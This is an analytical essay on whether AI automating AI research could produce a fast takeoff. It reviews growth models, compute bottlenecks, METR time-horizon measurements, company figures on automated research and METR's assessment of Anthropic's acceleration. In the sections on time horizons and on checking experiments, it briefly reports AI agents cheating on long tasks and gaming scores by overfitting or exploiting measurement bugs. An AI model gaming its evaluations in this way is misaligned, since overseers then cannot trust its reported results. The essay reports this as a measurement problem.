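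Most estimates also leave out progress after pretraining. Ho's review lists individual such improvements, each equivalent to using 5 to 30 times as much training compute, and the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, brought a roughly tenfold gain on some tests. OpenAI's staff and computers produced these improvements as well as better pretraining, so estimates that count all the inputs but only some of the results understate how productive research is.

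You can see how much this matters by putting different rates of software progress into Ho and Whitfill's calculation for OpenAI while keeping its inputs the same.

| Software progress per year | Where the rate comes from | r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, pretraining of small models | 0.35 |
| 2-fold | Low end of Ho's range | 0.6 |
| 3-fold | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, pretraining | 0.95 |
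| 10-fold | Ho's best guess, whole process | 2.0 |
| 50-fold | High end of Ho's range | 3.4 |

Published figures can support any value in the last column. The low values come from removing gains that depended on growing computing power, and the high ones from adding gains made after pretraining. Both corrections are reasonable, and nobody knows which is larger. I therefore think these studies are good evidence that r could be above 1, but not that this is likely. They are equally poor evidence for the sceptic's view that diminishing returns would stop an acceleration.

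Ho came to think an explosion driven by software alone was less likely, because the dependence on scale outweighed the faster measured progress. Even so, in an article for Epoch AI, Ho estimates about a 15% chance that software will improve a hundred-thousandfold within a single year. That would be about 17 doublings, compared with nine in 17 months in Chan and colleagues' calculation.

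## Could scarce computing power, data, time or human work stop the speed-up?

Even a high *r* wouldn't produce a fast takeoff if automated researchers ran short of something else they needed. The most obvious example is computing power for experiments, which they would all have to share.

How much a shortage of computing power matters depends on whether labour and computing power are substitutes or complements. Two inputs are substitutes, like gas and electric heating, if plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other. They are complements, like lorries and drivers, if each is of little use without the other.

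Suppose a company starts with one unit of research labour and one of experimental compute, and its research output is the harmonic mean of the two:

output = 2 ÷ (1/labour + 1/compute)

Output starts at 1. With ten times the labour and the same compute, it rises to 1.82. With a thousand times the labour, it rises to 1.998, and no amount of labour can raise it above 2. If output were instead the ordinary average of labour and compute, ten times the labour would raise it to 5.5 and a thousand times to about 500, with no ceiling.

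The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers' wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. The harmonic mean has a σ of 0.5. When σ is below 1 and the two inputs start out equally important, unlimited labour can multiply output by at most 2^(σ/(1−σ)). The table shows this ceiling and the effect of the ten-thousandfold increase in researchers discussed earlier, leaving out duplicated work.

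| σ | Output with 10,000 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 32 |
| 0.9 | 32 | 512 |
| 1 | 100 | None |
| 2 | 2,550 | None |

Even if labour and compute are complements, AI labour could still speed up progress a great deal. Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) describes a case in which they are only mild complements and unlimited AI labour speeds up progress about 30 times. Davidson was answering Epoch AI, which had argued that a software explosion would last only until compute ran short, because complements are common in the rest of the economy.

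The speed-up could last long enough to matter even if research effort hits a ceiling. Suppose that λ and β are both 1, that software now doubles every 4.5 months, and that research effort immediately jumps to a ceiling of 32 times its present level. Progress then slows as ideas get harder to find, but software still improves about 60-fold in the first year, compared with about sixfold at today's pace. With a ceiling of twice the present level, software improves less than fivefold, which is slower than today's pace because research effort has stopped growing.

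### What AI companies' spending shows

The main attempt to measure σ comes from Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They first work out what progress would need in order to keep accelerating with a fixed supply of computers:

- If σ is above 1, *r* has to be above 1, as in the simpler models.
- If σ is exactly 1, *r* multiplied by labour's share of research has to be above 1. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research, *r* has to be above 3. Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds that this adjustment puts all its central estimates below 1.
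- If σ is below 1, ideas would have to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible, since human researchers could then have started an explosion by themselves.

Whitfill and Wu then collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, pay, chip rental prices and the amount of computing used. Computing became far cheaper relative to researchers over this period, and the companies used much more of it per researcher. From the size of this response, Whitfill and Wu estimate a σ of 2.58, which would make labour and computing easy substitutes.

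Their second model counts experiments instead of raw computing power, and assumes that a useful experiment has to be nearly as big as the company's largest training run. If the price of a calculation falls tenfold while the largest run grows a thousandfold, an experiment of that size costs a hundred times as much. This model gives an estimate of −0.10 for σ. σ cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

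The two models lead to opposite conclusions because they differ on which input became relatively more expensive. In both, the companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing. If computing was getting cheaper, they were switching to the cheaper input, as you would expect if computing can substitute for researchers. But if the cost of experiments was rising faster than the cost of researchers, the companies were spending more on experiments because they couldn't replace them with more researchers.

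Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu didn't have figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed, and they admit that the assumption could make the second result badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90% of research and development compute and final training runs took 10%. Using the wrong ratio would be harmless if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

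The first result is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu calculate computing prices differently, σ falls from 2.58 to 0.89, just inside the range for complements, though with a ceiling of roughly 300-fold. Adding the size of training runs to the statistical model also reversed the result, which shouldn't have happened if raw computing power were the right thing to count. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

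### Learning from small experiments

The second model is too pessimistic if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. They already do this to some extent. Chan and colleagues point to scaling laws, formulas that predict a large model's performance from the trend across much smaller ones. If an experiment a thousandth the size of a frontier run is informative enough, a company can run a thousand of them for the price of one frontier run.

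A fixed advantage of this kind doesn't remove the ceiling, because the number of experiments still can't grow. But automated researchers might keep improving the advantage by finding better ways to extrapolate or choosing experiments more carefully. More labour would then produce more useful experiments from the same computers. This seems the best reply to the second model, although nobody has measured how much the advantage could improve.

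Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, identifies the same central question of whether the most important inventions show their value only at large scale. The transformer is an encouraging example because its advantage over the LSTM was already about eightfold in one of Gundlach and colleagues' small tests. A small experiment would have understated the transformer's value but still shown it. Other ideas may be useless until models are large, or may work in small models but fail in large ones.

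The history of AI research doesn't settle whether scarce inputs would stop the speed-up. A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* argued that the computing power used in AI research had grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet without either input becoming a hard limit. Another replied that the number of near-frontier experiments hadn't grown in that time, so on the pessimistic view this growth never tested whether there is such a limit.

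Chan and colleagues also suggest that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if companies had a tenth as many researchers. That seems right, but it is weak evidence that ten times as many researchers would speed it up dramatically. With the harmonic mean, cutting labour tenfold reduces output by 82%, while increasing it tenfold raises output by only 82%.

Ho and Whitfill propose experiments to get better evidence. One would randomly assign computing budgets to researchers and measure how much each group improves an algorithm. Another would test how often improvements found in small training runs carry over to large ones. A third would vary algorithms and training data separately, to find out how much software progress comes from data. However, testing an idea at frontier scale takes a frontier training run, which very few organisations can afford.

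Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents in place of human researchers to make the first experiment cheaper. An even cheaper option is for companies to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But the answers would be hard to learn from, because no manager could guess precisely enough to distinguish between values of σ. If the two inputs are equally important, doubling the researchers alone raises output by 33% when σ is 0.5, by 41% when σ is 1, and by 50% when the inputs are perfect substitutes. The differences become large only with a hundred or a thousand times the labour, which no manager has experienced. Giving very large numbers of AI agents a fixed computing budget therefore looks like the more useful test.

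### Training data

Developers have relied heavily on internet text and demonstrations by human experts. According to Chan and colleagues, internet text is on course to grow too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress after 2028. People may also struggle to demonstrate a task to an AI that is already better at it than they are.

Proponents reply that models can produce their own training data wherever a computer can check the results. A model makes many attempts at a mathematical or coding problem and learns from the ones that succeed. Much of AI research suits this method, because an agent can change training code, run it, and see whether the model learns faster. Biology suits it less well, because laboratory feedback is slower, noisier and more expensive.

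A shortage of data might therefore limit which abilities take off without preventing a takeoff altogether. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from the broad ones that matter for the rest of the economy. In their model, the feedback loop requires only the narrow abilities, so AI could improve quickly at software and mathematics but slowly at messier work. They consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration in everything. Such uneven progress would fall short of a full takeoff, but a system that was superhuman at research might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, which would ease the data shortage in other fields.

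### Training runs

Long training runs limit how many generations of models fit into a year, but faster software progress would help shorten them. If training became ten times as efficient, a company could match its last model in about nine days instead of three months. Companies normally use such gains to train a more capable model, but they could instead finish in about a month and still have the equivalent of three times as much training compute as before. So companies can partly choose how long the delay lasts, as long as training keeps getting more efficient.

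### Research that can't be split up

A company with more chips can run more experiments at once, but it can't always make each one finish sooner, because some training steps have to wait for earlier ones. This is part of a broader objection in Trammell (2026), *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*.

In the standard growth equation, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same factor, however many there are already. With enough researchers, progress could therefore be arbitrarily fast. Trammell finds this implausible, and gives the example of a robot factory. Hiring more of today's engineers, however many, wouldn't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

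A company couldn't try every possible model at once. A model with ten trillion settings would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions even if each setting could only be 0 or 1. So researchers have to choose what to try, learn from one another's results, avoid repeating work and combine what they find.

Trammell calls the tools for using many researchers at once "parallelization technology", and argues that research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or these tools. If the tools improve as quickly as the workforce grows, the usual predictions hold. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than AI software improves, there is still an explosion, but a slower one. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

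AIs that do research should be much easier to coordinate than human researchers. New copies can start with everything the existing ones know, without years of training, and copies can share code and experiment records. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain. But copies of one model tend to share blind spots, and Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

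A one-time gain might be enough for a fast takeoff. If a company could usefully employ only a hundred times as many researchers as it has now, and λ were 0.5, its progress would still be ten times as fast. Trammell himself thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion, and offers the argument mainly as a reason to distrust forecasts of its timing. To measure the size of the effect, he proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed period to work on the same task, such as making NanoGPT (a small language model) cheaper to train, and recording when extra agents stop helping.

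### The tasks left to people

All of these limits would apply even if AI did all the research. The economist Charles Jones, whose 1995 equation underlies most of the growth models, emphasises how human work limits progress while AI does only part of it. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he compares production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones points out that people now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive.

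If AI instantly does half of a job, the whole job goes only twice as fast. At 90% it goes ten times as fast, and at 99%, a hundred times. Most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks, which is why Jones thinks growth won't accelerate much until machines do the vast majority of tasks.

This is a good reason to expect a fast takeoff to come later than AI's most impressive abilities would suggest, but a much weaker reason to expect a slow takeoff. If AI learned to do the last 10% of tasks within a few months, years of modest gains would end in a sudden speed-up.

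Forecasts based on weak links therefore depend heavily on how quickly automation spreads. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate that in the tasks they studied, the productivity of machines and other capital has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than that of labour. According to a Princeton summary (2026), they attribute about half of past economic growth to automation. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that their model projects output about 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100.

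In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that even this is too slow and expects at least 30%, because automation will come earlier than they allow for. Both sides can accept the arithmetic of weak links and still disagree about how soon automation will come.

Weak links could also stop holding back AI research long before they stop holding back the whole economy. Research involves fewer physical tasks, and AI can take over more of the work as it gets better at research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models greater efficiency, which supplies more labour for the tasks AI can already do, separately from greater capability, which shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Suppose each doubling of the technology halves that share, and the tasks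 combine as in the harmonic mean. Once AI labour is plentiful, the same people can then produce four times as much research after each doubling, because they have half as many kinds of task to do and twice as much time for each. Weak links would not stop the acceleration as long as the human share kept shrinking this quickly. The model leaves out any shortage of computing power for experiments.

### Automating hardware research as well

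Progress outside software research could also help overcome these limits. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one field of research helps the others, and higher output pays for more research. In this model, growth becomes explosive if these two feedbacks are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

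Suppose that making software 1% better raises the yearly gains in software by 0.7% and in hardware by 0.4%, and that making hardware 1% better raises the yearly gains in hardware by 0.7% and in software by 0.4%. A field's percentage growth rate rises only if its yearly gains increase by more than 1% for each 1% it improves, so neither field can accelerate alone. But if both improve by 1%, the yearly gains in each rise by 1.1%, and progress speeds up.

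In one simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues assume full automation of software research and only 5% automation elsewhere. Growth in the simulation becomes infinite within six years. They also find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough.

This result counters the claim that weak links make an explosion impossible, but it only modestly supports a fast takeoff. Six years is too long to count as fast, even if much of the growth comes near the end, and better chips take years to reach data centres. "Fast enough" is also the point in dispute. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that there is no good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would hold back the rest.

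### Wider economic objections

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews nine objections to the idea that AI could make the world economy grow by more than 30% a year, about ten times the usual rate. The objections include physical bottlenecks, slow automation and a preference for goods and services that people produce. Erdil and Besiroglu thought most of the objections unlikely to be decisive, largely because the people who raise them rarely say how much growth the obstacle would still allow.

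A bottleneck may limit how much automation can raise total output, but the growth rate also depends on how quickly the increase arrives. If automation could only double the size of the economy, but did so in two years, growth would average 41% a year over that period.

Erdil and Besiroglu also show that explosive growth doesn't require AI to make discoveries. They estimated that hardware able to match a human brain would cost about $15,000 a year to run. If AI could do an average worker's job at that cost, an economy that invested about a fifth of its output could add AI workers fast enough to grow by more than 30% a year. The estimate leaves out the cost of robots for physical work and assumes software as efficient as the brain.

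They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. This forecast concerns economic growth, which could lag well behind AI's abilities.

They thought regulation was one of the few obstacles that might be strong enough to stop explosive growth. Preventing it for good would generally take lasting cooperation between countries, which they considered hard to achieve as AI gets cheaper to train. Slowing a takeoff at its start might be easier, because a handful of companies own the data centres it would need. Local opposition is already having some effect on the supply of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues report that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

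## How much AI research can AI do today?

Most growth models of a takeoff start when AI can do all AI research. As of late 2026, AI can't yet do that. AI agents (models that use a computer to carry out tasks) write most of the code at the leading companies, fix research infrastructure and run experiments. On some projects they also propose and test their own ideas. But people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, according to the *Technical primer* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

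### Time horizons

The best-known measure of how much work AI can do by itself is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced it in March 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of METR's original paper, gives the example of speeding up a Python program by using a graphics chip, which takes a specialist about eight hours.
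2. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times.
3. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
4. METR fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the length of the task, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has this form, where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the time horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer:

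success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

If *h* is two hours and *k* is 1, the agent should succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour ones.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, which AI agents usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

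AI time horizons have grown from seconds to hours since 2019. GPT-2's was about two seconds that year, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which re-estimated many of the figures with more tasks, puts the original GPT-4 at three and a half minutes and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours. In spring 2026, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours.

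The pace depends on the starting date. The last column of the table converts METR's doubling times into yearly growth.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The recent figures suggest that progress has sped up, but they cover fewer models and depend on which tasks METR uses. The doubling time since 2023 was 131 days with the newer set of tasks and 165 days with the older one. Part of the difference comes from GPT-4, whose estimated horizon fell by a third to a half when METR changed the tasks, making later growth look steeper.

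### Too few long tasks, and too many tidy ones

The measure is weakest for the longest tasks, which matter most for automating research. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on five of those and estimated the lengths of the other 26. The uncertainty was already large for Opus 4.5, whose horizon could have been anywhere from under three hours to about twelve. METR now considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it can't say how far the best models have gone beyond that.

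Agents also cheat. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports, from METR's work, that reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks of more than eight hours to be illegitimate. METR tries to find and rescore these runs, but any it misses would make the measured time horizon too long.

A 50% success rate is also a low standard for work that nobody checks. Metavert reports that for models with a horizon of 16 hours or more at 50% reliability, the horizon at 80% was three to four hours. Low reliability matters less where a computer can check whether an answer is correct, because the AI can try again. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

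A more serious problem is that METR's tasks are much tidier than most jobs. They come with clear instructions and a definite measure of success, and they require no knowledge of a particular company's systems. When METR says a task takes two hours, it therefore means two hours for a new hire or freelancer, not for someone who already knows the project. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

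METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, describes the same pattern at a larger scale. In one benchmark, MirrorCode, agents had to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing its source code. They completed tasks that would take people weeks. Agents can do very long projects when progress is this easy to verify, but METR found them significantly weaker at problems that required strategic judgment.

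### What the companies report

Only AI companies can see how much of their own research AI does. Two of them published their own measurements in September 2026.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: from 1% to 26%, March to August 2026 | AI research and development work that Claude completed with only high-level human supervision |
| Anthropic: from low single digits to over 80%, January 2025 to May 2026 | Approved code that AI wrote |
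| OpenAI: 3.1 in mid-August 2026 | Eight-hour days of agent running time for each day of human labour |
| OpenAI: over half, in the preceding six months | Successful tasks of four to eight hours in which a person had to intervene at least once |

Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D work, and Chan and colleagues cite this figure as evidence of how quickly automation is advancing. Most people heard the figure in this form, which Campbell (2026) also uses in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. A person still gives Claude its goal, so "leads" suggests more independence than the definition does.

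The gap between 80% and 26% shows that the share of code AI writes is, on its own, a poor measure of how much AI research it can do. An AI can write nearly all of a project's code while a person decides every hour what it should write next.

Even if Claude does 26% of the work, research won't necessarily go much faster. Suppose people used to do all of that 26%, and Claude now does it instantly. If the other 74% takes as long as before, the whole job goes only about 35% faster. In practice, Claude also helps with the other 74%, and researchers may use it for experiments they would never have had time to run. The rise from 1% within five months is more impressive than the level, since a few more increases of that size would leave very little of the work to people.

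In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to place outside evaluators in the company to monitor such figures. METR has since worked inside Anthropic, mainly to see whether progress had sped up. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders still can't check much of it.

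OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern" by September. OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company set and defined this goal and judged the result itself, but the definition is modest. A system that needs well-defined tasks is a long way from the automated researcher that OpenAI hopes to have by March 2028.

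The figure of 3.1 agent-workdays measures how long agents ran, not how much they achieved. An agent can do in minutes what takes a person hours, or spend all night on a mistake. "Researcher" here means anyone in OpenAI's research organisation, including managers and people who maintain infrastructure. The figure does show that staff find agents worth running on a large scale. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000.

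OpenAI's figures on success and intervention are more informative. Another AI system classified researchers' requests by how long a person would need to complete them, and judged whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July. However, OpenAI could include only tasks whose outcome was clear.

Agents have almost completely taken over at least one job: helping researchers fix broken experiments. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for this, but attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Fixing broken experiments is tedious and delays research, so this is probably better evidence of useful automation than the number of tokens or lines of code.

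### Tests of research itself

Several benchmarks test parts of the research process. In METR's RE-Bench (2024), AI agents and human experts worked on the same seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering. With two hours for each problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the agents. The 2024 agents found decent solutions quickly but gained less than the experts from extra time. METR's later results on long tasks suggest that this weakness is now much smaller.

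CORE-Bench tests whether an AI can reproduce the results of a published paper using its code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that success rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. PostTrainBench is closer to the work of building new models. It tests whether agents can carry out post-training, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. Chan and colleagues cite it, along with METR's results, as evidence that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days.

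In April 2026, Anthropic had AI agents work on the safety problem of how people could train an AI more capable than themselves. Researchers study this by having a weak model supervise the training of a stronger one and measuring how much of its full ability the stronger model shows. Chan and colleagues report that the agents, working autonomously, found better solutions than human experts had. This was original research, but people had already defined the problem and chosen a numerical score for solutions.

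In the other experiment, described in *Nature* in March 2026, an automated system carried out the whole research process, from generating ideas to running experiments and writing papers. Its developers submitted three papers to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, and one passed peer review. Workshops accept weaker papers than the main conference does, so the result shows that AI can produce an acceptable minor paper. Passing peer review doesn't show that a paper's ideas would help a company build a better model.

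More recent models still fail at some ordinary parts of research. OpenAI's GPT-6 couldn't solve some of the company's own research debugging problems, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. These failures are informative because the problems come from real work and agents are otherwise good at debugging. A few hard bugs can hold up a training run even if agents fix all the easy ones.

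Automatic tests can also overstate how much useful work AI can do. SWE-bench asks models to fix real software problems and uses tests to check their solutions. In March 2026, Whitfill, Wu and two colleagues reported that the people who maintain the software would reject many of the solutions that passed. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* puts the share at half and says that the maintainers objected to poor code and broken conventions. These faults matter less in an experiment that will run once than in software that people must maintain for years.

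In November 2026, Epoch AI ran a similar check on newer models, giving Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models tasks from its own staff's work. *Our latest work* reports that none of them met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, although Fable and Astra led its general index of AI capabilities.

### From mathematics to AI research

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a well-known podcast about AI, thinks these failures will soon matter much less. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) argues that AI will improve at AI research the way it did at mathematics. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. By 2025 they could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 they began to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

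The most famous example in the essay is the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. An OpenAI model solved it in 88 hours. Another OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about how many pairs of dots can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of dots on a page. AI also solved open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, although some of the first ones it solved may have been easy problems that nobody had seriously tried.

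From these results, Patel reasons roughly as follows:

1. AI made these discoveries by combining great persistence with knowledge of many neighbouring fields, in a subject where it could check its answers.
2. Progress in AI research also comes largely from trying many combinations of existing ideas and keeping those that work.
3. AI researchers can check their results too, by seeing whether a change makes training more efficient or produces a more capable model.
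4. So AI should soon make discoveries in AI research at a similar rate.

Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months.

Ord argued that AI can now prove a great deal but shows very little sign of asking powerful questions or opening up new areas of mathematics. Patel accepts this, but replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem without being able to do either. The lack of new theory should also matter less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, and often value a conjecture mainly for the ideas people develop while trying to prove it. An AI company will use a training method that nobody understands if it works.

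This seems right and is the strongest part of the argument. If companies mostly need someone to try thousands of plausible changes, AI can be extremely useful to them without being a great theorist.

Patel's example for the second premise is weaker. Patel and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas think people could have invented the transformer two years earlier, because many researchers had already recognised the value of attention, the transformer's central mechanism. That may be true, but it is easy to choose the right ideas after someone has shown which ones work. In 2015 there were many other promising ideas to combine, and most of them failed. A machine would have had to test a great many combinations to find the transformer, so it matters how many resources each test takes.

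### Proofs are cheap to check

A computer can check a formal proof quickly, and a proof that passes is correct, whereas an experiment in AI research uses computing power, takes time and can give the wrong answer. How much this difference weakens the comparison between the two depends on how big the experiments have to be.

If one AI-generated idea in a thousand works, a company would need about a thousand tests to find it. If each test used $20 of computing, the search would cost $20,000, which is trivial for a company that spends billions. If each test needed a $1 million training run, the search would cost $1 billion. The analogy with mathematics works well when a test costs $20 but badly when it costs $1 million.

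Random errors are less of an obstacle when a company can repeat its tests. Suppose it has about 1,000 ideas, only one of them good, and a cheap test that always passes the good idea but also passes 5% of the bad ones. The first round leaves the good idea and about 50 bad ones. A second round leaves two or three bad ones, and a third will probably remove those. The extra rounds add only about 5% to the number of tests.

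An idea that improves small models but fails in large ones will pass every small test, so repeating the tests won't reveal the problem. Small tests can also underestimate a good idea. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage is much smaller in small experiments than in large ones. Nobody knows how often small tests make either kind of error.

An AI that searches hard for a high score may also find a way to get the score without doing the research. It could overfit the test data, for example, or exploit a bug in the code that measures performance. Agents have cheated on METR's long tasks, so this is a practical problem. A proof checker is much harder to fool, if someone has stated the theorem correctly. Companies can make their tests harder to exploit, but this takes skilled work that they may have to repeat for every new kind of experiment.

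AI's performance in mathematics is therefore good evidence that AI will take over the parts of AI research that have quick and reliable tests, such as making training code run faster. It is much weaker evidence that AI will soon do all AI research, as most of the growth models assume.

### Choosing what to study

Mathematicians spent decades writing down precise problems before AI began to solve them. AI research has no comparable list, but an AI can always work on getting more ability from the same computing power. It still has to choose among countless possible experiments, and a bad choice wastes resources when each experiment is expensive.

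Good judgment about which ideas to test can make up for a shortage of computing power. In the example where each test costs $1 million, finding an idea that works costs $1 billion if one in a thousand works. If better judgment meant that one in ten of the ideas tested worked, finding one would cost about $10 million. So predicting which ideas will work may matter more for a takeoff than carrying them out quickly.

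There is some evidence that AI can judge which research is worth pursuing. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which language models, in some situations, predicted more accurately than human experts which research ideas would succeed. They also cite Anthropic's finding that AI sometimes makes better choices about the next step in a project. Both tasks involve choosing between existing options, which is easier than thinking of a good one.

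OpenAI sorted its agents' output into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results, and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of it. This is limited evidence that agents can't plan well, because a one-page plan can take thousands of lines of code to carry out. Researchers may also keep the planning for themselves because they enjoy it or don't yet trust the agents with it. A fairer test would give agents and experienced researchers the same computing budget for several months, let each group choose its own experiments, and compare the models they produced.

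## Is AI already speeding up AI progress?

AI is probably already speeding up AI progress at Anthropic. METR estimates that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, and that AI now causes most of the speed-up. This is the most direct evidence so far that the feedback loop in the growth models exists in practice. But Anthropic has kept most of the underlying data secret, and the pace of progress can double once without continuing to increase.

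### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their assessment on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team amounted to about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

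Brinsa explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that the team used Anthropic's own scores for the company's unreleased models instead of testing them itself. The team also learned when each model became available to most employees. Outsiders usually see only the public release date, and by then a model may already have helped to build its successor.

METR's main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. It jointly estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast they rose afterwards.

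| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |

The main analysis implies that Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress in one year. Its 95% interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The range in the second row comes from changing assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed, and Brinsa reports that most alternatives fit the data about equally well.

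METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR's overall judgment also draws on evidence other than benchmarks, and most but not all of the team agreed with it. The judgment covers only well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models are nearing the maximum score on many of the benchmarks.

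### One big jump or a faster trend?

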